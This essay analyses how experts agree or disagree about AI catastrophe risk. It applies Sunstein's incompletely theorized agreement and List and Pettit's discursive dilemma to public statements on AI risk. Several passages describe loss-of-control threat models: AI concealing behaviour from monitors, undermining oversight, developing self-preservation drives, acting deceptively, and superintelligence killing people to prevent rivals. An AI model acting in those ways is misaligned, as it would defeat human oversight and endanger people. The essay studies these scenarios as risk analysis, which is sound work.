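# Levels of expert agreement on AI risk: possibility, priority, mechanism and remedy

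## Four questions on which experts can agree or disagree

Worries that machines might escape human control are about as old as the computer, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced them. These worries grew again as artificial intelligence (AI) systems became more capable, and company heads, academics and governments have since signed several joint statements about the danger. Some people cite these statements as proof that the experts agree, while others cite disputes among the same experts as proof that they don't.

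In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed the best-known statement on AI risk, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. In its single sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories call for making it "a global priority" to reduce the risk that AI drives humanity extinct, and they place this risk beside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

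A signatory has affirmed that AI could cause human extinction, since calling for a risk to be reduced implies that it exists, and that the danger belongs in the same class of public concern as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatory has not said how likely extinction is, when it might happen, what sort of system would cause it and how, or who should do what about it. A biologist who fears that terrorists will design a virus with a chatbot could sign, and so could a computer scientist who fears a system that resists shutdown, even if the biologist thinks the computer scientist's worry is science fiction. One of them may want to halt AI development while the other wants a careful company to develop advanced AI first.

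Experts can agree about AI risk at four levels: whether AI could cause a catastrophe (possibility), how much attention or resources this danger deserves compared with other problems (priority), what causal steps would lead to it (mechanism), and what people should do about it (remedy). Many people suspect that joint statements mostly express agreement on possibility and priority, which a person can affirm without explaining how harm would occur or what would prevent it. This may be true of only some documents.

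### Tests for a text

To find out, one needs a way of telling which level a given sentence reaches.

| Level | Question | A writer or signatory reaches it by |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | asserting that the outcome can happen, with or without a probability |
| Priority | Does the danger deserve attention or resources compared with other problems? | ranking the danger against other problems |
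| Mechanism | How would AI systems lead to the catastrophe? | giving causal steps; naming a hazard is not enough |
| Remedy | What should people do? | naming an action, an actor to take it and a condition for taking it |

The tests and the readings based on them are the author's own. The drafters did not sort their sentences this way, and a signatory with firm views at all four levels may have left out two to keep the text short. A gap in a joint document therefore shows what the signatories did not jointly commit to, not what any of them believes.

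A text can also address a level weakly or strongly. The 2023 sentence addresses possibility without giving a probability or a date. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went further in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, disastrously and permanently. This specifies a kind of outcome and a rough date, but still no probability. The probabilities that experts do give vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% for an existential catastrophe and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Agreement on possibility alone tells us little, because Yampolskiy and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would both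 agree that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Claims about priority also range from weak to strong. "Researchers should take this seriously" barely ranks the risk against other problems. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk puts it "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but signing it did not commit anyone to moving money away from pandemic preparedness. A call to move that money would be a much stronger claim.

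Field's own survey of 111 AI experts shows how far apart two claims about concern can sit. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. They need not have contradicted themselves, since one can want colleagues to work on a problem and still think the public alarm about it excessive. (Only a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the percentages say little about the profession as a whole. The overlap is the useful part.)

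Most texts that seem to describe a mechanism only name a hazard, such as "cyberattacks" or "misaligned AI". An expert consensus from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, goes slightly further. According to the summary in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the experts agreed that better AI performance at tasks such as pathogen design lowers the expertise needed for biological misuse, which could create major public health risks. This is only a partial mechanism, because the summary leaves out how an attacker gets materials, why defences fail and how an outbreak grows into a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is stricter and models a risk as a path from a hazard through an event to a harm, so critics can dispute each link separately.

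Remedy has the most demanding test, because a proposal must specify an actor, an action and a condition. "We must regulate AI" fails on two of the three. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, does better. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its request that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which specifies an actor and an action. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives the condition, describing tools for slowing development if it ever becomes necessary. As described there, the condition is thin, because it leaves open who would judge that slowing had become necessary and on what evidence.

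### Why the levels are not a ladder

People don't have to settle these questions in order, from possibility up to remedy. The employees' request for a way to slow down does not depend on which disaster slowing down would prevent. Their letter, reprinted in Zvi's commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, first expresses hope for a much better future, which it calls uncertain. It then turns to the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, and to the difficulty of predicting how much that would speed things up. An employee could sign because the pace itself is alarming, without a settled view about what comes after. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement among people who do not share, or do not state, the theory behind it.

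Experts can also have a much stronger account of a mechanism than of a remedy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give one of the most detailed causal accounts in the debate, but they concede that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. They do propose ways to slow it.

Experts can also agree on a mechanism without agreeing that it is a priority. The academics in Field's survey leaned slightly towards the view that advanced AI systems will develop self-preservation drives (an average of 3.35 on a scale where 3 is neutral), which is one step in a common account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. They leaned almost as much towards the views that the risks are overstated (3.27) and that AI that can outperform humans is too far away to worry about (3.18). Averages can't show whether the same people held all three views,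 but a person can consistently accept that a causal path exists and judge it too distant to spend money on now.

Priority does seem to depend on possibility. It is hard to rank extinction from AI beside nuclear war while believing it cannot happen, so experts who call it a priority normally accept at least a small chance of it.

### Three mechanisms that recur

Three accounts of how AI might lead to catastrophe are common, and people who sign the same statement may have different ones in mind.

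**Loss of control** means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it lists three conditions that must all be met. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as concealing its behaviour from monitors and carrying out long plans. It needs a propensity to use them harmfully. And people must deploy it where it has the access to do damage. The propensity could arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned an unintended goal, though its behaviour had looked right throughout training. Some sceptics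 argue that systems will never acquire the capabilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

**Misuse** is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, and it can happen even when the AI does what its users want. A person or group with a hostile aim uses an AI system to supply skill or labour they lack, an attack follows (with a pathogen, say, or malware against a power grid), and the defences fail. Misuse can overlap with loss of control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel study of 272 experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) separated weapons and cyberattacks, where a human uses the AI to attack, from dangerous capabilities, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledged, however, that an AI that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Someone might also instruct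 a system to escape human control, which would begin as misuse and end as loss of control.

In the third account, humans gradually lose power to institutions that AI runs, even if nobody attacks and no AI system rebels. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and consumers. Once AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that do not. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. The winning firms' growing wealth shapes policy and opinion, which makes it harder to use the state to protect people's place in the economy. In the end, people cannot command resources or influence outcomes, and might not be able to meet even their basic needs.

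In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account runs only one way. Each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička would instead expect people to notice, organise and fight back, perhaps violently. It is a good objection, and he could make it only because Kulveit and colleagues wrote down the steps of their mechanism.

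The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control as they come to depend on AI. The passive kind resembles the gradual scenario. An expert worried about "loss of control" may therefore mean either kind, and the two call for quite different precautions. Below, "loss of control" without an adjective means the active kind.

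### No common threshold for catastrophe

"Catastrophe" is also a vague term. It means harm on a very large scale, but researchers choose how large for each study. Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy, all within five years. Taken literally, the first two thresholds equate one death with 100,000 dollars in losses. A panellist who pictured cyberattacks on banks could find the definition much easier to meet than one who pictured a plague. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that panellists may have imagined different causal paths to them.

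Other surveys framed the question differently. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparably grave and permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's summary of the results, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at between 60 and 80%, others called it low, and a third group declined to estimate it. A survey of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews, summarised in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, covered the whole century, and more than four in ten respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

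Definitions of a single mechanism can vary in scope. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for the possibility of recovery, while the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear path to regaining control. A bill before the US Senate includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which, read literally, would cover a coding assistant that edits the wrong file.

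Stix and colleagues propose sorting events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. Their scale runs from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. They leave gradual disempowerment off the scale because they consider it too uncertain to place.

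These differences can make experts appear to disagree when they don't. An expert might think there is a 20% chance that AI causes 100 billion dollars of damage by 2030 and a 0.1% chance that it ends humanity by 2050. Saeri and colleagues would record that person as worried, while Svenska Dagbladet would record them as calm. Two people can just as easily appear to agree when they don't, if both say "catastrophe" but one means a financial crash and the other means human extinction. Readers can therefore interpret a probability of catastrophe only if they know how much harm counts as a catastrophe and by what date.

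## How people agree on a conclusion without sharing a theory

Like the drafters of a joint statement, judges with different philosophies have to produce one text, often quickly, and then go on working together. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, argued that they mostly leave their philosophies out of it. They agree on who wins the case and on a fairly narrow reason, without trying to settle what ultimately justifies that reason.

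The same thing happens outside courts. A law to protect endangered species can win the votes of people who think humans have duties to nature, people who want stable ecosystems, and people who hope an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. They can vote for it without settling who is right, though they may have to settle that later if there is only enough money to save one species, such as the plant or a wolf.

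### Where the theory can stop

Sunstein says a person has completely theorized a subject only if they accept a general theory and every step from it to a concrete conclusion, which hardly anyone does. He sorts incomplete agreements by which part is missing.

Sometimes people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely specified". Legislators often create regulatory agencies this way. They agree that rules must be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and officials who weren't part of the agreement have to work out what the words mean.

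People sometimes agree on a mid-level principle but disagree about the theory behind it and how it applies to specific cases. For example, they may agree that a government must show a clear and present danger before it restricts speech, but disagree about whether the reason is social benefit or individual rights, and about whether the police may stop a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

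Sometimes people agree on a particular outcome and a modest reason for it. Judges deciding whether to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling that stood until 2022, needed to agree only on the outcome. They could vote to keep it because they respected precedent, cared about women's equality, or thought that banning abortion would do little to protect fetuses in practice.

This last kind interests Sunstein most, since judges have to decide cases. The 2023 statement on extinction risk is much closer to the general principle, since its signatories differ about what follows from it. It also has something of the mid-level principle, since they differ about why the danger deserves priority. An outcome in Sunstein's sense would be more like "this company may not release this model until an outside laboratory has run these tests". His defence of incomplete theorization is mainly a defence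 of agreements about particular cases, so citing it in support of a general statement about AI risk misapplies it.

### Why leave the theory out?

The United States Sentencing Commission, which wrote guidelines for punishing federal crimes, is one of Sunstein's main examples. Its seven members might have ranked crimes by how much punishment each one deserves, but they disagreed on the ranking. Ranking could also have pushed sentences up, as some members kept insisting that the crime in front of them was worse than the ones already ranked. They might have chosen the sentences that best deter crime, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to differences in crime. Instead, they started from the average sentences that judges had been giving, and gave modest reasons where they departed from them. Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission before he joined the Supreme Court, later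 said it hadn't rationalized the whole thing because "we couldn't."

Sunstein gives seven reasons for thinking that such agreements are good as well as common. Three are about getting along. People can make decisions without agreeing on first principles, judges can avoid needlessly attacking one another's deepest convictions, and losing becomes bearable because someone who loses a case hasn't had their whole outlook rejected. Three more are about the limits of what people know. A single theory of free speech or property is likely to be too crude for the variety of things people value, and busy judges have no time to perfect one. If lawyers had finished their theory of equality early on, the law might have frozen before people saw that other kinds of discrimination resembled racial discrimination. The last reason, that a legal system has to treat past decisions as fixed points, has no obvious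 counterpart in AI risk.

The reasons about getting along apply fairly well to AI experts. The reasons about knowledge apply less well, because many of the disagreements Sunstein discusses concern values. A judge can decide a case sensibly without ever finding out whether free speech rests on social benefit or individual rights. Experts who disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe disagree mostly about facts, and a remedy they choose without settling those facts may do nothing. Sunstein thinks it appropriate to contest convictions that rest on demonstrable errors of fact, but few of the possible errors about AI can be demonstrated yet.

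He also points out that people can know that something is true without entirely knowing why, as they know that snow melts and that dropped objects fall. But people know these things from having watched them happen, and nobody has watched an AI catastrophe, so this isn't a good defence of experts who feel sure that AI is dangerous but can't say how it would do the damage. The Sentencing Commission also had experience to fall back on when its members' theories conflicted, in the form of thousands of past sentences.

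Sunstein writes that agreement is "no guarantee of a good outcome". Everyone might agree on what a rule against working before the age of twenty means, but it would still be a bad rule. The Sentencing Commission may have built its guidelines on past judges' ignorance or prejudice. So if AI experts agree on a statement or a policy without sharing reasons for it, somebody still has to ask whether it is right.

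### Rawls's overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for the idea that citizens with different religions and moral philosophies can endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own view. Sunstein considers this idea related to his own, but says Rawls is more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions and use that agreement politically. Sunstein's own interest is in how people can agree on particulars despite disagreeing about abstractions.

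The logic behind both, as the political theorist Christian List (2002) explains in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, is that a person's fundamental beliefs may entail a practical conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't entail the beliefs. Someone might want environmental protection because future generations have rights, because animals have rights, or because disasters ruin the economy. You can infer very little about which of these a person believes from their support for the policy. List places Rawls's consensus among the less fundamental, more practical judgments, which sounds like the opposite of Sunstein's reading. I don't think they conflict, because a principle of justice is concrete compared with a religion and abstract compared with a court case.

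The 2023 statement resembles Rawls's consensus more than a court ruling, because its signatories agree on something abstract but would disagree about particular cases. But Rawls wanted principles substantial enough to govern a society's basic institutions, and one sentence about priorities could not do that.

### Carrying the idea over to AI policy

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who work on AI governance, proposed that people in AI policy should deliberately seek incompletely theorized agreements. They worried about a rift between researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and researchers concerned with much more advanced AI. Policymakers who see a divided field may treat it as a set of interest groups, and Stix and Maas thought a united front would have much more influence. They cite the histories of nanotechnology, genetic engineering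 and missile defence in support. They recommend setting a theoretical disagreement aside when nobody is likely to resolve it soon and a shared practical problem is urgent.

One of Stix and Maas's examples is limiting tools that let authorities covertly steer what people see and believe. One camp might want the limits because companies and governments already manipulate people, while the other might fear that one generation or party will someday use such tools to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas suggest that the camps could also cooperate on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others might misuse.

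Stix and Maas's camps disagree largely about which problems deserve attention now and what today's policies can achieve, so their disagreement is partly about priority. This differs from the split between, say, people who fear misuse and people who fear loss of control, but the same method applies, with the same three drawbacks that Stix and Maas acknowledge.

The agreement may be brittle because the parties never examined their differences. They don't know what would make their interests diverge, so a change in the technology could split them without warning. The agreement is also a stopgap, since over longer periods people need to argue about the underlying questions. A hasty agreement on one policy might cut off a conversation that would have led both camps to prefer another.

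The drawback most relevant to joint statements is that an agreement may never produce a policy. Stix and Maas point out that a certification scheme with named safety tests commits people to something, while the principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development hardly does. They call an agreement stuck at such principles "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because the parties have stopped debating their differences without settling on a concrete policy. They advise keeping such agreements tied to clear, actionable goals. They also admit that their proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the deeper disputes are intractable for now, and that others may contest both assumptions.

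### Nine experts and three mechanisms

An invented example illustrates how experts can agree that a catastrophe is possible while disagreeing about the mechanism, and how this affects remedies. Suppose nine experts consider three ways AI might cause a catastrophe, at most one of which can happen, so their probabilities can be added. The experts split evenly over which mechanism they fear most, and each gives that one a probability of 12% and the other two 1% each.

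| | Loss of control | Misuse | Gradual loss of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts who mainly fear loss of control | 12% | 1% | 1% | 14% |
| Three who mainly fear misuse | 1% | 12% | 1% | 14% |
| Three who mainly fear gradual loss of power | 1% | 1% | 12% | 14% |
| Experts who put the risk above 10% | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

All nine experts could sign a statement that the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If they voted on whether the risk from loss of control alone exceeds 10%, six would say no, and six would also say no for each of the other two mechanisms.

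Now suppose that each expert supports a remedy only if they estimate that it cuts the total risk by at least five percentage points. Only three experts would support a measure that eliminates misuse and does nothing else, because the other six think it removes a single point. This remedy is specific, meaning that it makes sense only if a particular mechanism is a serious danger. A broad remedy reduces harm from several mechanisms at once, as incident reporting might. If a broad remedy halved all three risks, every expert would estimate a reduction of seven points, and all nine would support it.

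The broad remedy is nobody's favourite, though, because each expert would rather eliminate the mechanism he or she fears, which is worth 12 points. If each expert named one measure, the three specific remedies would get three votes each and the broad one none. In a head-to-head vote, the broad remedy would beat any specific one by six to three. The panel can therefore appear split or unanimous, depending on the question.

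The example favors agreement by assuming that one measure can halve all three risks, that the experts agree about its effect, and that it costs no more than the alternatives. If it cut each risk by only a third, each expert would expect it to reduce the total by 4.7 points, and it would win no votes. The result also depends on the experts being evenly split, since a specific remedy against misuse would pass easily if six of the nine feared misuse. The assumption that only one mechanism can happen matters much less. If the three were independent, each expert's total would be 13.8% instead of 14%.

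The example also shows how new evidence can break such an agreement. If loss of control is ruled out and the experts simply remove it from their lists, the three who mainly feared it will put the total risk at 2%, while the other six will put it at 13%. Three of the nine will then no longer agree with the unanimous statement. If evidence later rules out misuse as well, only three will still put the risk above 10%.

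### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars noticed some time ago that a court's votes on the issues in a case can conflict with its vote on the verdict. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, extended the point to any group that bases its judgments on reasons. In one of his cases, three employees who own a company agree to introduce a clocking-in system if it would either raise productivity or reassure everyone that colleagues are doing their share of the work. One employee thinks it would raise productivity, another thinks it would reassure people, and the third thinks it would do neither. Two of the three therefore want the system, although two of the three reject each reason for it. They would adopt the system if they voted on the conclusion, but not if they voted on each reason and derived the conclusion from the results.

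In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List connects this to Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized" agreement. In List's example, legislators unanimously want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. When they try to add a declaration explaining why, a majority rejects every proposed wording. List uses Sunstein's term for decisions that a group takes on the conclusion alone, which stretches it beyond the courts Sunstein wrote about.

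The nine experts vote almost exactly as List's legislators do, with three experts in place of each legislator. The difference is that the legislators should protect the habitat only if at least one of the reasons is good, whereas the total risk can exceed 10% even if no single mechanism does (three at 5% would be enough). So the panel's votes on the 10% threshold don't strictly contradict each other. The votes would contradict each other if the panel voted instead on whether each mechanism has at most a 1% chance. Six of the nine would say yes for each mechanism, which implies a total of at most 3%, but all nine put the total at 14%.

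Each camp thinks the other two are worrying about the wrong thing. The total risk is 3% if every camp is right about the others' mechanisms, and 36% if every camp is right about its own. The agreed figure of 14% would be correct if one camp had all its numbers right, but the other six experts would then have reached it from wrong estimates.

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can fully remove the difficulty. Roughly, when three or more people vote on logically connected questions, no rule can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count everyone equally, treat every question alike, answer all of them, and always give consistent answers. A group has to give up at least one of these conditions. It can vote only on the conclusion, which is the incompletely theorized route. It can vote on the reasons and accept whatever follows, even if most members reject the result.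 It can require a large supermajority and leave many questions open, or it can talk until its members' views are closer together.

Discussion helps most if it produces an order in which, for every question, the experts who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. In his 2002 paper, List shows that majority votes are consistent when voters can be lined up this way. Suppose the most sceptical experts accept no mechanism, the next accept misuse, and the most worried accept both misuse and loss of control. They would disagree a great deal, but their majority votes would be consistent. The nine experts can't be lined up this way, because whichever camp is in the middle accepts a mechanism that both its neighbours reject.

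How often this happens to a panel depends on how the experts' views are distributed. In List's calculations for three possible reasons, a large enough group will almost certainly accept the conclusion and reject every reason if each member independently has a 21% to 50% chance of accepting each one. If there is even one reason that each member is more likely than not to accept, the conflict almost disappears. One should therefore expect this conflict in a field where each mechanism has a sizeable minority of believers.

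### Does agreement on the conclusion count as evidence?

If many experts say that AI is dangerous but no mechanism convinces most of them, an outsider might reasonably wonder whether to trust the overall verdict. In List's analysis, the answer depends on what the experts are good at judging.

In one of his cases, scientists must judge whether significant global warming, which could have several causes, will occur. Each scientist is more likely than not to be right about this, but has less than an even chance of picking the right cause. A large panel will almost certainly be right if it votes on the conclusion, but if it votes cause by cause, it will reject each one and may wrongly announce that there is nothing to worry about.

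In the opposite case, the experts judge each mechanism fairly well, but most reach the wrong overall conclusion. Suppose that three mechanisms are all harmless, and that each expert independently has a 70% chance of judging each one correctly. Only about a third of the experts will get all three right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%). The rest will wrongly believe in at least one danger, though they will differ on which. If a large panel votes on whether any danger exists, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm, while separate votes on each mechanism would have correctly rejected all three.

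In both cases, as with the nine experts, there is broad agreement on the danger but no majority for any account of it, so an outsider can't tell from this pattern which case applies. It helps to know how the experts reached their totals. Someone who argues that people have never controlled anything more capable than themselves, and who declines to guess how things would go wrong, is claiming to be in the climate scientist's position. Someone who examines separate scenarios and adds up the ones that seem plausible runs a greater risk of a false alarm. Experts on AI risk do both, sometimes in the same essay. List's results also assume that the experts make their errors independently, which is doubtful in a field where people read the same papers. If they share their errors, a thousand signatures may be little stronger evidence than a few dozen.

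When any one reason would be enough to establish a danger, voting on the conclusion raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers than voting on each reason separately. People who think that ignoring a real catastrophe is much worse than preparing for an imaginary one therefore have grounds to prefer voting on the conclusion.

Voting on each mechanism separately also rewards insincerity. List reports a result he obtained with Franz Dietrich: when a group votes on reasons and any one reason suffices, voters who care mainly about the final decision do best to endorse every reason for the conclusion they favour. If the nine experts mainly wanted the world to take AI risk seriously, each would vote for all three mechanisms, including the two he or she considers negligible. The panel would report unanimous agreement on all three, although six of the nine experts would privately doubt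 each one.

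## What short public statements commit their signatories to

Someone who signs an open letter endorses a conclusion that other people have worded. Organisers rarely ask for reasons, so all nine experts in the invented panel could sign the same sentence without learning that they fear different things. The wording determines what they have agreed to, and it varies considerably among the best-known public statements about AI risk.

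### Four texts, read closely

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May.

The signatories first state that AI systems that rival human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". This is a weak claim about possibility, since a profound risk could be anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. They then cite earlier principles under which people should manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". This claim about priority is also weak, because it treats AI as important without ranking it against climate change or pandemics.

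The signatories then ask four questions about whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation. Asking these questions doesn't commit the signatories to any answers, and the questions point towards quite different disasters. The closest they come to describing a mechanism is a complaint that labs are racing to build systems that even their creators can't "understand, predict, or reliably control". Such a race sounds like the start of a disaster, but the signatories don't describe the later steps.

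The footnote that supports the opening claim doesn't settle the matter either, because a signatory could accept the claim based on any one of the twelve works listed there and think the others mistaken. The works include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a paper on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, a study of how language models might affect jobs, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models.

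The remedy is much more definite. The signatories want all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and they want governments to impose a moratorium if the labs don't act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The threshold was vague because nobody had a measure of what counts as "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation.

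The extinction statement of May 2023 has 22 words. Its signatories affirm that extinction from AI is possible, without giving a probability, and that reducing the risk should be a priority. The statement is strong on priority because it is the only one of the four texts that ranks AI against other dangers. The closest it comes to a remedy is "mitigating", an aim it doesn't assign to anyone in particular.

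Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at a United Nations meeting in New York in September 2025. Its signatories warn of "unprecedented dangers", including engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, but do not explain how AI would lead to these harms. They add that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, yet people keep giving these systems more autonomy, and that many experts warn that meaningful human control will become harder in the coming years. This partly describes how humans could lose control of AI, but the signatories do not say what would happen if they did, and they report the experts' warning without quite making it themselves.

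The Call says governments should reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, which is now less than three months away, but it doesn't contain a single red line. It is an incompletely specified agreement in Sunstein's sense, because people can agree that there must be limits and disagree about every limit. It is also hard to see what a red line against mass unemployment would forbid, since thousands of companies could each replace a few workers without any of them doing something a treaty would ban.

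The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025 and had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. In 30 words, its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports developing it.

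The 30-word statement doesn't say that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, although the call for a ban implies some such concern. A paragraph labelled "Context" mentions concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction, but it is outside the statement, so it isn't clear whether signatories endorse it. The statement also doesn't say who would impose the ban, presumably governments, or who would decide when a scientific consensus exists. Before the ban could be lifted, scientists would have to work out the mechanisms by which superintelligence could go wrong and then agree that it won't.

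| Text | Possibility | Priority | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Weak: "profound risks" | Weak: important, but unranked | Weak: hazards, mostly as questions | Strong: labs pause for six months, or governments step in |
| Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Weak: extinction, without a probability | Strong: beside pandemics and nuclear war | None | None |
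| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Weak: "unprecedented dangers" | Weak: urgent, but unranked | Weak: hazards and part of a loss-of-control story | Strong on actor and date, but no red lines given |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Weak: implied only | None | None | Strong on the ban and the terms for lifting it, but no actor named |

The labels are rough. I count a remedy as strong if an outsider could check fairly easily whether it had happened, and a stricter reader might rate the 2025 texts lower for their missing parts. On any reasonable rating, though, only the extinction statement stops at possibility and priority. The other three are strongest on remedy, and the four together contain very little about mechanism.

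### Why the organisers wrote so little

The Center for AI Safety writes in its preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might overcome this obstacle and open up discussion. It also wants to create "common knowledge", meaning something everyone knows that everyone else knows, of how many experts and public figures take these risks seriously. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and seeing Geoffrey Hinton's name on a list will probably reduce that fear. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on an online forum, the organisers hoped to bring the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without embarrassment.

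A causal account would have worked against that purpose. Everyone who signs a text has to accept all of it, so each added claim can only reduce the number of people willing to sign. List's legislators had the same problem when they tried to explain why they were protecting a habitat. The longer pause letter gave people more to object to, and some of its signatories soon publicly qualified their support. The Future of Life Institute replied that not all of them agreed with the letter "a hundred percent" and that this was fine, and its next major statement was 30 words long.

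The organisers of the Red Lines call say they deliberately left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations they were courting would not have signed. They wrote about losing meaningful human control instead, because this would come before most of the worst outcomes and policymakers found it more concrete. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, which announced the initiative, defended the general approach in a remark reprinted in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). He argued that nations that can't agree on what they want to do with AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

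The superintelligence statement's brevity brought in signatories who agree on little else. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), they include the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

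An organiser can fairly reply that a one-sentence statement was never meant to explain what would cause the harm. I find this convincing for the extinction statement, whose organisers wanted to open the subject to discussion, but less so for the 2025 texts, because whether a remedy will work depends on what causes the harm. A ban on superintelligence would do little to stop a terrorist from designing a pathogen with a less capable model. Someone who mainly fears that could sign a statement calling for the ban and see it succeed while the danger stayed much the same.

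### What signatories say when they have more room

Some signatories have explained elsewhere how they think the harm would happen. Nate Soares, who was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he signed the pause letter, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the same institute, starts from the book's argument that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, on anything like the present understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues themselves write that AI systems might kill people on purpose, for example to stop them from building competing systems, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

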